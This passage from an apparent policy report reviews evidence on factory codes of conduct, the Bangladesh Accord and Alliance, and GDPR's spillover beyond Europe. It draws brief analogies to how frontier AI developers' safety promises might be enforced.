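HP's records allow a more precise comparison between countries. Distelhorst and colleagues studied 484 audits from 2005 to early 2009 and visited 45 factories to check the reports, which mostly matched what they saw. For the 137 factories that HP had audited at least twice, they calculated the share of the code's items each met at its latest audit.

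| Location of factories | Labour | Health and safety | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| China (77 factories) | 54% | 44% | 69% |
| Other developing countries (34) | 84% | 73% | 85% |
| High-income countries (26) | 94% | 71% | 82% |

The gap barely changed when the researchers allowed for how often HP had audited a factory, whether its managers had taken HP's training, how much HP bought from it and whether it published its own social responsibility report. None of these factors reliably predicted compliance.

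China's regulators were similar in quality to those in the other developing countries, but China gave campaigners and workers' groups less freedom. Distelhorst and colleagues think this caused much of the difference, and use factories in Mexico and China to show how.

In Guadalajara, Mexico, HP's auditors found that factories were testing job applicants for pregnancy and repeatedly hiring and firing agency workers to avoid paying benefits. Under pressure from HP, employers agreed to settle complaints with the help of CEREAL, a local labour rights group. CEREAL handled more than 4,000 claims, each in one to three months, compared with one to three years in the courts. By 2009 none of HP's Mexican suppliers was breaking the code's rules on agency workers.

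In Shenzhen, China, HP's auditors noted that a maker of networking equipment had no union. The factory then set up a branch of the official state-run union, chaired by one of its own personnel managers. A year later, only 3 of the 16 workers the auditors interviewed knew the union existed, and the factory was underpaying overtime. Chinese suppliers as a group improved significantly on only two labour items, one of which was freedom of association. Some of that improvement may have consisted of setting up unions like this one.

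Local officials also weakened the code's requirement that factories obey national law. China limited overtime to 36 hours a month, but factory managers said labour bureaus had promised not to enforce the limit until overtime reached nearly three times that level. In the Czech Republic, by contrast, tighter state regulation and HP's findings together improved conditions for agency workers. *Complements or Substitutes?* (Locke, Rissing and Pal, 2013) examines in more detail how private codes and state enforcement interact at HP's suppliers.

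China is the only country in its group, so the statistics cannot separate the effect of its weak civil society from the effects of its other distinctive features. Toffel and colleagues provide a broader test, covering 21,836 factories in 47 countries. They left out violations of union rights, which auditors judge differently from country to country.

Press freedom was the strongest local predictor. In countries where it was one standard deviation higher, audits recorded 1.7 fewer violations, a reduction equal to 27% of the average. More protective labour laws were associated with 0.4 fewer violations. The number of international campaign groups per person made no significant difference. This need not contradict the Mexican case, since CEREAL was a local organization, and international groups may choose to work where conditions are worst.

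Buyers' home countries mattered too. Factories had about one fewer violation when public concern for social and environmental causes in those countries was one standard deviation higher. This suggests that public pressure on a brand at home can improve conditions for workers abroad.

These are differences between averages, however. The variance in violations within countries was about twelve times the variance between them, so a buyer who knows only which country a factory is in knows little about that factory.

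### Labour rights in law and in practice

Governments show the same gap between text and conduct. In *Trade-based Diffusion of Labor Rights*, Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash (2009) asked whether countries that export to places with strong labour rights come to protect those rights better themselves. They studied 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002, focusing on the rights to form unions, bargain collectively and strike.

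The researchers drew on reports by the US State Department, the International Labour Organization (ILO) and a union federation, and recorded 37 kinds of violation. These included faults in the law, such as a ban on strikes in certain industries, and abuses in practice, such as violence against union leaders. The researchers therefore gave each country one score for its laws and another for its practices. They then calculated each country's trade exposure, much as Perkins and Neumayer did for car exports. Trade exposure is the average labour-rights score of a country's export markets, weighted by each market's share of its exports.

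When a country's export markets scored one point higher on labour law, on a scale from 0 to 28.5, its own laws scored about 0.3 points higher three years later. The effect was already clear after one year. The effect on labour practices was less than half as large and became statistically significant only after three years. A country's overall openness to trade had no significant effect on its laws or practices.

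Greenhill and colleagues had expected this difference. Foreign buyers and campaigners can read a statute but cannot easily see what happens on a factory floor. Passing a law is also cheaper for a government than enforcing it. Trade agreements with enforceable human rights conditions were likewise associated with better labour laws but no detectable improvement in practice.

The effect is an average, and some countries are far from it. In 2002 the Democratic Republic of the Congo sent 68% of its exports to Belgium, which gave it an exposure score of 27.4, but its own laws scored only 10.25. Much of the evidence also comes from comparing countries with one another. When the researchers compared each country only with itself over time, they reported significant results for a version of the model that left out income and population. Countries that sell to Europe may therefore differ from others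 in ways that trade did not cause.

### The case for codes

Distelhorst and Locke write in *Does Compliance Pay* that early researchers hoped consumers and campaigners could use codes to raise standards where unions and regulators were weak. Audit results give this hope some support. HP's suppliers improved significantly on 12 of 20 items between their first and latest audits, including most health and safety items. In the records that Toffel and colleagues studied, auditors found about four fewer violations in a factory's sixth or later audit than in its first.

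Neither study includes factories without audits, so conditions may have been improving anyway. Factories also made little progress on pay and hours. The share of HP suppliers that followed the wage rules was 57% at both the first and the latest audit, although auditors had by then started checking for unpaid training time.

Better evidence comes from Indonesia, where campaigners targeted the suppliers of Nike, Reebok and Adidas in the 1990s. *Multinationals and Anti-sweatshop Activism* (Harrison and Scorse, 2010) compared wage growth at foreign-owned and exporting firms in the targeted regions or industries before and after the campaigns began. Real wages rose substantially at the targeted firms. Investment and profits fell, and smaller plants became more likely to close, but Harrison and Scorse found no significant effect on employment.

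These gains depended on more than the brands' promises. *Improving the conditions of workers?* (Harrison and Scorse, 2005) explains that the Indonesian government, under pressure from the United States, sharply raised the minimum wage in the same years. An earlier version of the study, *Moving Up or Moving Out?* (2004), reported that real wages for unskilled workers at targeted plants rose by 50%, but that figure combines the effects of the campaigns and the minimum wage. Demand for Indonesian shoes and clothes was also growing, so factories could pay more without cutting jobs overall. The study measures the effect of campaigns that singled out a few famous brands, and a code without such a campaign might have achieved much less.

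In Cambodia, a foreign government supplied the reward that brands often withhold. From 1999 to 2004, the United States let Cambodia export more clothing in return for enforcing its own labour laws, and the ILO sent monitors into the factories. Clothing and textiles made up 80% of the country's export earnings. Compliance was imperfect, but Greenhill and colleagues cite studies that found good protection of union rights and working conditions, and several American brands increased their orders.

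Such leverage works better in some countries than in others. *Enforcing International Labor Law with Trade Incentives* (2025) found that American trade pressure was more likely to improve labour conditions in countries that vote with the United States at the United Nations. A country's dependence on the trade at stake was a poorer predictor. The paper concludes that the pressure works more through reputation and strategic calculation than outright coercion.

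Brands can also make compliance cheaper. Nike encouraged clothing suppliers in 11 developing countries to adopt lean manufacturing, a way of organizing production that cuts waste and relies on workers to spot defects. *Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?* (2017) followed more than 300 factories and found that adopting lean manufacturing reduced violations, mostly of rules on wages and hours, by 15 percentage points, but had no effect on health and safety. Factories seem to have improved where better treatment of workers also helped production.

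### Companies that do the regulated work themselves

Like factories under one code, two AI developers could publish the same capability thresholds but run different tests or respond differently to the same result. The factory studies suggest looking at the conditions around each developer, such as whether journalists can report on it, whether employees can safely complain, and whether a regulator will act on what journalists and employees reveal.

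An important limit of this comparison is that Nike and HP wrote rules for other companies, and much of the failure arose in the dealings between buyer and supplier. Frontier developers mostly train, test and guard their models with their own staff. Toffel and colleagues cite research by the political scientist Layna Mosley, who found that trade with multinationals from rich countries raised labour standards in developing countries only when the multinationals owned the production there. One developer's practices should therefore vary less between its offices than those of Nike's suppliers vary between countries. The factory evidence applies better to developers based in different countries, or to a developer that relies on other firms to run its models safely.

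AI developers build their own models, which also removes a check that Nike has on its suppliers. When Nike's auditors fail a factory, Nike can move its orders, and the factory bears most of the cost. A developer whose own testers find a dangerous capability has to delay its own product. If it hires outside testers instead, it is paying for its own audit, as some factories do.

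## Factory safety in Bangladesh: the Accord and the Alliance

On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building full of garment factories in greater Dhaka, collapsed and killed more than 1,130 people. Foreign clothing companies responded with two separate safety programs for their Bangladeshi suppliers. Members of the Accord, most of them European, signed a contract that trade unions could enforce. Members of the Alliance, most of them North American, took on less legal risk. The two programs ran in the same country and industry over roughly the same five years, so comparing them gives some idea of how much it matters whether a company's promise is binding.

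### Why earlier audits had not prevented the collapse

Many large buyers already monitored their Bangladeshi suppliers through their own programs (Boudreau 2024, *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*). Yet labour organizations counted at least 128 deaths and 1,866 injuries in the country's clothing industry in the year before the collapse.

Subcontracting made the usual weaknesses of factory audits worse. Large factories passed orders to small ones to save money and meet deadlines, according to an early version of *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2020). A brand's auditor could therefore approve the factory that took an order without seeing the one that filled it. Several small factories often shared a building that was not designed for industry. Rana Plaza had a permit for commercial use, but illegal renovations had made room for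 more factories. State inspectors announced their visits in advance, and after finding a violation they had up to three years to return.

Campaigners had proposed a stronger safety agreement before the Rana Plaza collapse. The Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights network, recounts that the clothing company Gap spent much of 2011 discussing the agreement and contributed to its text. In October 2012 Gap declined to sign and kept its own monitoring, which gave workers no role and did not bind the company. So the Accord was partly an existing plan that companies became willing to sign after the collapse.

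### Two programs in one industry

Major retailers first discussed a single response. The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), dated 19 days after the collapse, committed its signatories for five years. According to *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, a history by the Accord's successor, the International Accord, the first signatories were 40 brands, eight Bangladeshi unions and two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI.

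The companies and the unions each chose up to three members of a steering committee, and the International Labour Organization provided a neutral chair. The committee appointed a safety inspector who could not work for any company, union or factory, and who had to publish inspection reports within six weeks. When the inspector called for repairs, the brands that used the factory had to require it to make them by a fixed date. If the factory still refused after warnings, the brands had to stop buying from it.

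The brands also had to agree terms with their main suppliers that made repairs affordable, or help with the cost in some other way. For the first two years, they had to keep their orders from these suppliers at or above the previous level, as long as this was commercially viable. Each brand paid up to $500,000 a year toward the program.

A union that thought a brand had broken these promises could enforce them in three steps:

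1. It took the complaint to the steering committee, which had 21 days to decide by majority vote.
2. Either side could appeal to arbitrators, whose decision was final.
3. If the brand did not comply, the union could ask a court in the brand's home country to enforce the award.

Several American retailers refused to sign the Accord and soon afterwards founded the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Its 29 members included Walmart, Gap, Target and Costco, and together accounted for most North American garment imports from Bangladesh. Like the Accord, the Alliance inspected buildings and required repairs, and a factory that failed to comply lost the business of all 29 members. But the members' own commitments, including those on paying for repairs, were less binding than the Accord's.

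### Why companies divided by home region

Boudreau attributes the American refusals to the unions' role and the arbitration clause. Under that clause, unions could have enforced an award against an American retailer in American courts. Lawsuits threaten companies more in the US than in Europe because US law allows large class actions and jury awards. A retailer's lawyers could also worry that plaintiffs in other cases would cite its safety promise against it.

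Fear of American courts explains only part of the division. The Alliance had Canadian members, such as Hudson's Bay and Canadian Tire, and some American brands accepted binding terms. PVH, which owns Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, began discussing a safety agreement with campaigners in late 2011. Calvin Klein, Tommy Hilfiger and American Eagle all signed the Accord's 2021 successor, according to Fibre2Fashion's *77 brands commit to garment workers safety with International Accord* (2021).

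This split by regime is unusual because the law of the buyer's home country mattered most. Two neighbouring factories subject to the same Bangladeshi law could come under different programs because one supplied H&M and the other supplied Walmart.

### Repairs and arbitration

The Accord and the Alliance together oversaw 60–70% of the industry, and the government oversaw the rest. NYU Stern's *Bangladesh Factory Safety* (2017) counted 2,156 active repair plans four years after the collapse.

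The Accord, which had 220 brands by July 2015, eventually covered factories with about 2.5 million workers. Repairs took longer than planned. As the Accord entered its final year, more than 400 factories had finished over 90% of their repairs, but only 65 had finished everything required by the first inspections, according to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The Alliance covered about 1.2 million workers. It said in its final report that its factories had completed 93% of repairs and that 428 had completed all the material items in their original plans, according to Just Style's *Bangladesh Alliance releases final factory safety report*.

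These figures do not show that the Alliance did better. Its report came out more than a year after the Accord's figures. It had also suspended 179 factories over its lifetime. Many of them were presumably slow to make repairs, so suspending them would have raised the average among those that stayed. Both programs also reported on their own work.

Factories outside the two programs did much worse on at least one legal duty. J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty policies, reports that by mid-2017 only 210 of the 1,549 factories under government oversight had formed the safety committees required by law. But these factories may have been smaller or poorer. PBS's *5 years after the world's largest garment factory collapse* reported that safety had improved at the larger factories that dealt directly with Western retailers.

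The unions IndustriALL and UNI used the arbitration clause twice, in July and October 2016, against two global fashion brands whose names the tribunal kept confidential. According to IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018), the unions complained that the brands had neither made their suppliers fix hazards in time nor ensured that the suppliers could afford to. The tribunal ruled in September 2017 that it could hear the claims, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018). Both brands settled before the hearing planned for March 2018, so the tribunal never decided whether they had broken the agreement.

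The brands paid more than $2.3 million in all. One of them agreed to put $2 million toward repairs at more than 150 factories, an average of at most about $13,000 each, and $300,000 into IndustriALL and UNI's fund for supply-chain workers. The amounts are small for global brands, but the unions would have had no way to demand them under an ordinary code of conduct.

Despite a binding clause on affordability, the factories paid for most repairs themselves while buyers pressed them for lower prices. In an early version of their paper, Bossavie and colleagues report that some factories raised workers' production targets to cover the cost, and others closed. The Accord launched a program of direct financial support only as it entered its final year.

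### Wages and working conditions

If safety costs money, employers might recover it by paying workers less. Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2023), in the published version of *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers*, tested this with six rounds of Bangladesh's labour force survey from 2003 to 2016. They compared how the jobs of garment workers and other workers changed after the collapse, both in the districts with most of the export factories and elsewhere:

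effect = (change for garment workers − change for other workers, in export districts) − (the same difference in other districts)

The first subtraction removes changes that affected all workers in the export districts. The second removes changes that affected garment workers everywhere, including those who did not make clothes for foreign buyers. The remaining difference should be the effect of international pressure, if nothing else changed garment jobs in the export districts at the same time.

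Working conditions improved by 0.80 standard deviations, and wages rose by about 10%. The measure of conditions covers sick leave, maternity leave, written contracts, injuries, hazards and harassment (Nagashima 2024, *Does international scrutiny improve workplace safety in the manufacturing sector?*). Wages could rise along with safety if employers had previously been powerful enough to pay workers less than a competitive market would.

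The finding on wages is less certain than the one on conditions. The 2020 version used the same surveys but compared garment workers with a weighted mix of other industries. It also found better conditions, but estimated that women's wages had fallen by about 20% three years after the collapse. Neither version can isolate the effect of the Accord or the Alliance, because the government also raised the industry's lowest minimum wage from 3,000 to 5,300 taka a month and buyers became warier of subcontractors.

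### Boudreau's trial

Boudreau tested whether factories obey a safety law better when foreign buyers enforce it. In July 2013 Bangladesh began requiring factories with 50 or more workers to have a safety committee with equal numbers of workers and managers. Owners resisted because they saw the committees as a step toward collective bargaining. The government took more than two years to publish the detailed rules and then did little to enforce them.

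The Alliance planned to enforce the requirement in stages, which let Boudreau choose at random which factories went first. The trial covered 84 factories with nearly 92,000 workers in total; 41 factories started at once and 43 waited. In the first group, committee members received two days of training and drew up an action plan. For six months, the factories had to send the Alliance evidence that they were carrying out the plan, and those that repeatedly failed to do so risked suspension. Researchers visited each factory three times over about ten months to interview workers, check documents and, on the later visits, inspect the production floor. The Alliance helped fund the trial but had no right to review the paper before release or to block it.

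Four factories dropped out. Among the other 80, the differences between the two groups, in standard deviations, were:

| Measure | About 5 months after the first visit | About 10 months after the first visit |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the committee law | +0.22 | +0.22 |
| Safety conditions and awareness | +0.16 | +0.08 (not significant) |
| Job satisfaction and mental well-being | −0.14 | +0.07 (not significant) |

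At the second visit, 56% of committees in the first group had carried out a risk assessment, compared with 15% in the group still waiting. Workers in the first group also made about 15% fewer visits to factory clinics, although only 62 factories had usable records. Boudreau found no harm to wages, employment or productivity.

Most of the improvement came from factories whose managers already met often with workers. Compliance rose by 0.36 standard deviations at those factories and by a statistically insignificant 0.08 at the others, where job satisfaction fell.

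The Alliance's records overstated some factories' compliance. In 13 of the 36 factories that had joined the program by the second visit, the committee had not carried out a risk assessment, but the records showed one for all 13. The researchers concluded that a couple of factories had falsified the record. At a few others, managers had done the assessment without the committee.

The trial cannot show whether safety committees prevent disasters. No worker died at the factories during the study, and the committees did not speed up building repairs. Factories waiting their turn also improved, perhaps because their managers knew it was coming, so the true effect may be larger than the measured one.

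All of these factories supplied Alliance members, so the trial shows that suppliers respond when buyers threaten to leave, even without an Accord-style contract. It does not show what would lead reluctant buyers to make that threat.

### Extension to Pakistan

More than 190 companies renewed the Accord in 2018 and agreed to hand its work in Bangladesh to a national body of brands, unions and manufacturers, which they set up in 2020. The 2021 agreement extended the commitment to other countries, subject to feasibility studies. By November 2023, when the current agreement took effect, the Accord also had a program in Pakistan. The current agreement lasts three years and renews automatically for another three years.

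The International Accord announced in September 2026 that 300 brands from 26 countries had signed, the most for any version of the agreement. These brands bought from more than 2,000 factories in Bangladesh and Pakistan, which employed over 3.4 million workers. Accidents have continued, including a gas cylinder explosion and fire later that month at a textile factory in Savar, the area where Rana Plaza had stood.

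The Alliance closed at the end of 2018, as planned. Of its 29 members, 22 joined a successor called Nirapon, which was still working in Bangladesh in mid-2023. Several former members also take part in a building-safety program in Cambodia, India and Vietnam. Companies from both the Accord and the Alliance have taken factory inspections to other countries.

### Whether binding terms made the difference

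Christy Hoffman, UNI's general secretary, said in 2018 that the Accord's legal force had led factories to fix tens of thousands of potentially deadly hazards. The contract may not deserve all the credit, since Alliance factories also reported finishing most repairs. But the Accord could have influenced the Alliance's results, because the two coordinated their work and Alliance members knew that critics would compare them.

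The scale of the Rana Plaza disaster may help explain why companies acted, but it cannot be the only reason. A factory fire in Karachi, Pakistan, had killed more than 250 workers seven months earlier, yet the Accord's signatories did not commit to programs outside Bangladesh until 2021.

The concentration of buyers probably explains more of the repairs than arbitration does, because buyers were concentrated in both programs. Clothing made up 81% of Bangladesh's exports in 2016, and the two programs covered most of the industry. A factory that fails one brand's audit can look for another customer, but a factory that 29 large buyers drop together has far fewer customers left to approach.

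The contract mattered most for the brands' own obligations. Threatening to drop a factory does not make a brand pay for repairs or enforce deadlines, and the two settlements show that unions could obtain money from brands that had fallen behind. But this evidence comes from one country, and companies chose which program to join, so those that accepted arbitration may already have been more willing to spend money on safety.

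Frontier AI developers are in a similar position to the brands because they write the promises that outsiders might want to enforce. Governments can make such promises enforceable by statute, as California now does. To make them enforceable by contract, developers would need to sign with someone who has a reason to pursue a breach, as the unions did, and accept an inspector who can publish findings. Many leading developers are American, so they would face the same courts that worried American retailers. A binding agreement might therefore attract the developers with the least to fear from lawsuits, while the others set up a looser one.

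## European data-protection law and how online companies applied it elsewhere

When the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018, online companies had to follow it in Europe and decide what protections to offer users elsewhere. Researchers who compared companies' privacy policies and websites found a more mixed response than is commonly described. The common account, repeated in The Brussels Times' opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* (2026), is that multinationals usually found it more efficient to adopt GDPR-style standards everywhere.

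### What the GDPR requires and whom it covers

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground to collect, use or share personal data, such as the person's consent or the company's own "legitimate interests", whose limits regulators and courts decide. *Cost-Based California Effects* (Frankenreiter, 2022) describes the main duties. A company that relies on consent must explain each intended use of the data and let people withdraw consent at any time. It generally cannot turn away customers who refuse to share data that the service does not need. People can also ask what data a company holds about them, have it corrected, have it deleted when the company no longer needs it, and take a copy to a competitor.

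Companies must also collect only the data they need. Before the GDPR, the highest fine for a privacy violation ranged from €12,000 to €600,000, depending on the country. The maximum is now €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The GDPR covers businesses in the EU wherever their customers are. It also covers businesses elsewhere if they offer goods or services to people in the EU, regardless of citizenship, or monitor those people's behaviour there. It generally does not apply when an American website serves a customer in Texas.

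An American shop that changes how it treats German customers is only obeying EU law. A *de facto* Brussels effect occurs when the shop makes the same change for customers in Texas, whom the law doesn't cover. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, complains that people use "the Brussels effect" loosely for the law's reach abroad as well as for voluntary adoption by companies and copying by legislatures.

### Microsoft and Facebook in 2018

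In May 2018 Microsoft announced that it would extend the main GDPR rights to its consumer customers worldwide, although most countries had no law requiring this. These rights included seeing, correcting and deleting their data and taking it elsewhere.

Facebook announced new privacy protections for everyone, wherever they lived, a month before the GDPR took effect. European law then covered its users in Africa, Asia, Australia and some other regions because their contracts were with its Irish subsidiary. But before that date, Facebook moved about 1.5 billion of these users to contracts with its American company. Frankenreiter reports that some commentators thought its main reason was to prevent European enforcement actions over how it treated them.

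Microsoft volunteered a promise it had no duty to make, while Facebook used a voluntary promise to replace what would have been a legal duty. A user in Kenya might not have noticed any difference between the two companies' policies, but could no longer ask a European regulator to hold Facebook to its policy. A frontier developer could do something similar by changing which subsidiary supplies a model in a given country.

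Facebook said it would use facial recognition only if users turned the feature on. Users in the EU had to opt in, but Facebook switched the feature on automatically for many Americans. American law had not required Facebook's promise, but the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its own privacy policy. Facebook's handling of facial recognition was part of the alleged misconduct behind its $5 billion settlement with the commission in 2019.

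### Whether American services treated users alike

Supporters of the Brussels effect often cite Google and Facebook, which rewrote their privacy policies for users everywhere. To find out whether these companies were typical, Frankenreiter collected weekly copies of the privacy policies of 693 heavily visited websites from November 2017 to October 2019. The sample included 357 popular American sites, none of them run from the EU, and 336 sites for users in Germany or the United Kingdom. He studied policies because outsiders cannot see most of what companies do with personal data, and because a company that breaks its policy risks punishment.

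Between April and July 2018, the European sites' privacy policies grew by an average of 60% and the American sites' by 17%. More than a third of the American sites added no new text, and only 18% rewrote their policies as thoroughly as Google and Facebook did.

European and American sites may differ in other ways, so Frankenreiter also compared 67 services that had a separate policy for each market. About half of them added noticeably more new text to the European version than to the American one. Amazon and Facebook-owned WhatsApp, for example, rewrote their policies for Europe but not their American ones.

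A revised privacy policy does not always give users new rights. Pinterest's revised policy for American users listed the rights to see, correct and delete data, but said that only users in the European Economic Area had them. Frankenreiter therefore used a sample of 246 sites whose policies researchers had read and scored on nine GDPR requirements, such as telling users they can have their data deleted. European sites met an average of 1.6 requirements in April 2018 and 6.1 in October. In October, American sites met an average of 3.0 for their European users and 1.2 for their American ones. Of the 150 American sites, 52 met more than half of the requirements for Europeans, but only 10 did so for Americans.

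Some companies later took back what they had offered. In April 2018 Airbnb's American policy let any user ask the company to erase their personal information. By January 2019 the policy offered full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions".

Frankenreiter then tested the usual explanation for the Brussels effect, that treating customers differently costs too much. Among the 70 American sites that had strengthened their policies, larger sites were more likely to give Americans and Europeans the same rights, and the share of European visitors made no significant difference. If cost were the main reason, small sites should have been more likely to treat everyone alike, because they have fewer users over whom to spread the cost of a second system, and so should sites with many European visitors.

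Dating and adult sites were especially likely to extend the rights to Americans, perhaps because their customers care more than most about privacy. Frankenreiter suggests that the largest companies may have wanted to persuade American regulators that no new law was needed. Facebook also had a scandal to contain. In a summary for ProMarket, he notes that it announced its new policy soon after revelations that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had misused its users' data.

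The sample of seventy sites is small, and the greater public scrutiny of large companies could hide an effect of cost. Counting websites also understates how many people received the promise, since four of the five biggest online providers chose to apply GDPR-style policies worldwide. But if those companies could have treated Americans differently at little expense, they can start doing so whenever the promise becomes inconvenient.

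### Identical policies and offices in Europe

*Filling the Void* (Marotta-Wurgler and Davis, 2024) seems at first to contradict these results. The researchers compared the policies on firms' American and European websites and found that 75% of firms used the same policy for both. Their sample had 177 firms from a range of markets, according to *Catching Spills* (2024), NYU Law's interview with them.

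The researchers also found that firms were more likely to extend a GDPR protection to Americans if it was cheap to provide. They found no support for the idea that firms did this because they feared punishment if a European resident happened to use the American site.

The strongest predictor was whether a firm had a physical presence in the EU. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis suggest that compliance staff carry norms and resources across borders within a company. For example, an American lawyer may take the GDPR more seriously when European colleagues keep saying how important it is. If so, an AI developer with a safety or legal team in Europe might apply European practices more widely than a rival that only sells there. But a European office also brings more of a company's work under the GDPR, so some of these firms may instead have been cautious about where the law applied.

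The 75% figure can be reconciled with Frankenreiter's results because a company that ignores the GDPR everywhere also has a single policy. Of the 150 American sites in Frankenreiter's scored sample, 92 did not favour Europeans, but at least 82 of those met no more than half of the nine requirements for anyone. A single policy therefore does not show that a company treats its users well. Davis himself told NYU Law that many American policies still do not comply with the GDPR, and that compliance is imperfect even in the EU.

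### Tracking by websites outside the law's reach

*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) measured what websites did rather than what their policies promised. When someone opens a web page, the page often contacts other companies' servers to load advertisements, count visitors or play a video, and each contact can pass on information about the visitor. Some of these companies respond with a cookie, a small file that lets them recognize the device later.

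Anyone can record these contacts from outside. Peukert and colleagues used records of 110,706 websites, collected about every two weeks from May 2017 to November 2018. They grouped the sites by the owner's location and by whether the site had a European audience. The number of contacts had been rising for years, so they estimated how far it suddenly dropped below each group's trend when the GDPR took effect.

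| Website owner and audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Change in outside domains contacted | Change in outside domains that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner in the EU, EU audience | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| Owner in the EU, audience elsewhere | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Owner outside the EU, EU audience | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Owner outside the EU, audience elsewhere | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

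About 62% of the websites were in the last group. They reduced tracking although the law did not require it, which suggests a small *de facto* effect. These sites had contacted an average of about 15 outside domains, so a 2.2% drop is roughly a third of one domain per site.

The decline was also temporary. By November 2018 the sites in the last group were contacting more outside domains than before the GDPR. Their use of cookies returned to its old level by October and then fell again. Peukert and colleagues speculate that the second fall was a response to new versions of the Safari and Firefox browsers that blocked tracking cookies. If they are right, changes made by two software companies reduced cookie use for users outside Europe, which the GDPR had done only briefly.

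The study has no control group, because any website in the world might have reacted to the GDPR. The researchers checked whether the Cambridge Analytica scandal explained the drop, and found that contacts with Facebook's servers fell much more after the GDPR than after the scandal. Legal uncertainty is harder to rule out as an explanation. It was unclear in 2018 when a foreign website counted as targeting Europeans, so some owners may have cut tracking in case the law applied to them.

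### Why the results differ

The studies measured different things. A company can limit the right to deletion to Europeans by adding a sentence to its privacy policy and checking where each request comes from. But a website that removes an advertising tool from its pages usually removes it for all visitors. Frankenreiter acknowledges that his method would miss such changes, and that changes to a site's structure are harder to restrict to one group of users.

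This may also explain why large sites were more likely to extend rights to Americans, while less popular sites accounted for most of the reduction in tracking. A large company can afford engineers to maintain separate versions of a page, and can improve its reputation with a generous policy. A small company is more likely to install or remove a ready-made tool for all visitors, and few people read its privacy policy.

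In an AI safety policy, duties owed to particular people or authorities, such as reporting incidents to a regulator, are most like a right to deletion. A developer can easily limit them to one jurisdiction. Its tests for dangerous capabilities are more like a website's shared code, because one test can serve every market.

How long a change lasts matters as much as how far it spreads. A study that ended in June 2018 would have found a clear effect on tracking outside Europe but missed the later rebound. Airbnb's policy also looked more generous in its first months than the following January.

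### Laws modelled on the GDPR

Legislatures have copied the GDPR more consistently than companies have. More than 160 countries now have a data privacy law. Some of these laws are older than the GDPR and others borrow only parts of it, so nobody can say exactly how many are copies. But Greenleaf regards the *de jure* effect, in which other legislatures adopt significant parts of the GDPR, as one of the most important forms of European influence.

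The GDPR restricts sending personal data out of Europe, but companies can send it freely to a country that has an "adequacy decision", a European Commission finding that the country protects data well enough. Japan, South Korea and Argentina have such decisions. A country that wants its outsourcing or software firms to handle European data has a commercial reason to adopt laws similar to the GDPR and seek an adequacy decision.

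Adequacy decisions cannot explain most of the copying, however, because fewer than 20 countries and territories have one. Others may have copied the law in the hope of getting one, or for reasons unconnected with trade. Schwartz (2019), in *Global Data Privacy*, argues that the European model is easy for other countries to copy into their own law, and describes adequacy talks as collaborative. He thinks it too simple to say that the EU imposes its privacy rules through market power.

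By 2024 numerous federal privacy bills had failed in the United States. The California effect predicts that companies already following the GDPR will want their rivals to bear the same costs, which should have made the United States a likely place for a national copy. Davis told NYU Law that voluntary compliance could help such bills by giving lawmakers something to build on, or hurt them by making reform seem less urgent.

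### How far enforcement matches the text

A legislature can copy the GDPR's wording without matching its penalties. Brazil's data protection law, passed in 2018, shares many of the GDPR's principles and rights but caps fines at 50 million reais per violation. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, which for a global technology company could be hundreds of times as much. Greenhill and colleagues found a similar gap in labour rights, where trade improved countries' laws more than their practices.

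Even in Europe, enforcement lags behind the text of the law. Of the 96 European sites in Frankenreiter's scored sample, 23 still met no more than half of the nine requirements four months after the GDPR took effect. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which oversees many American technology companies because their European headquarters are in Dublin, had more than €4 billion in uncollected fines in late 2025, according to Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package*. Companies in Ireland do not have to pay while they appeal, so they may still pay these fines, but the size of an announced fine is a poor guide to what a company has paid.

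### Data that must stay in one country

By contrast, some governments have data-localization laws, which require companies to store certain data in the country where they collect it. A company cannot satisfy these laws with one worldwide system.

China's Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in 2017, contains such a rule. In February 2018 Apple handed operation of its iCloud storage service for users in mainland China to a state-owned company in Guizhou province. Apple also moved the encryption keys for these accounts from the United States to China. Chinese authorities that wanted a user's data previously had to go through the American legal system, but after the move they could use Chinese law.

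Apple sold much the same phones in Shanghai and Chicago and said in both places that it cared about privacy, but who ran the servers and which government could order access to them differed. Comparing Apple's public statements in the two countries would have missed most of this difference. AI developers' promises to protect model weights could run into the same problem if a government required the weights to be stored on servers run by a local company.

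Other companies have left a market instead of dividing their systems. Russia blocked the professional network LinkedIn in 2016 because it did not store Russian users' data in Russia, so those users lost the service rather than getting a stricter or laxer standard.

Strict rules do not always protect users. Frankenreiter points out in ProMarket that if cost pushed companies to apply the strictest rule everywhere, censorship could spread as easily as privacy protections. Online companies can easily localize their services, which limits the reach of both European privacy rights and repressive laws.

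### Europe's plans to loosen the GDPR

The EU is now reconsidering the law that others copied. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to European digital laws, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The Commission said it wanted to simplify the rules and make Europe more competitive. The campaign group noyb called the package "the biggest attack on privacy rights in years", according to Agence Europe's *‘omnibus’ simplification package marks start of long battle over EU’s digital framework*.

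The proposal would have narrowed the definition of personal data, which determines what the GDPR covers. It would also have changed the rules on scientific research and fully automated decisions. Member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, resisted much of this. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a compromise text that dropped these changes. It still had concerns about the provisions on AI development, and in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) it urged lawmakers to reject the whole package.

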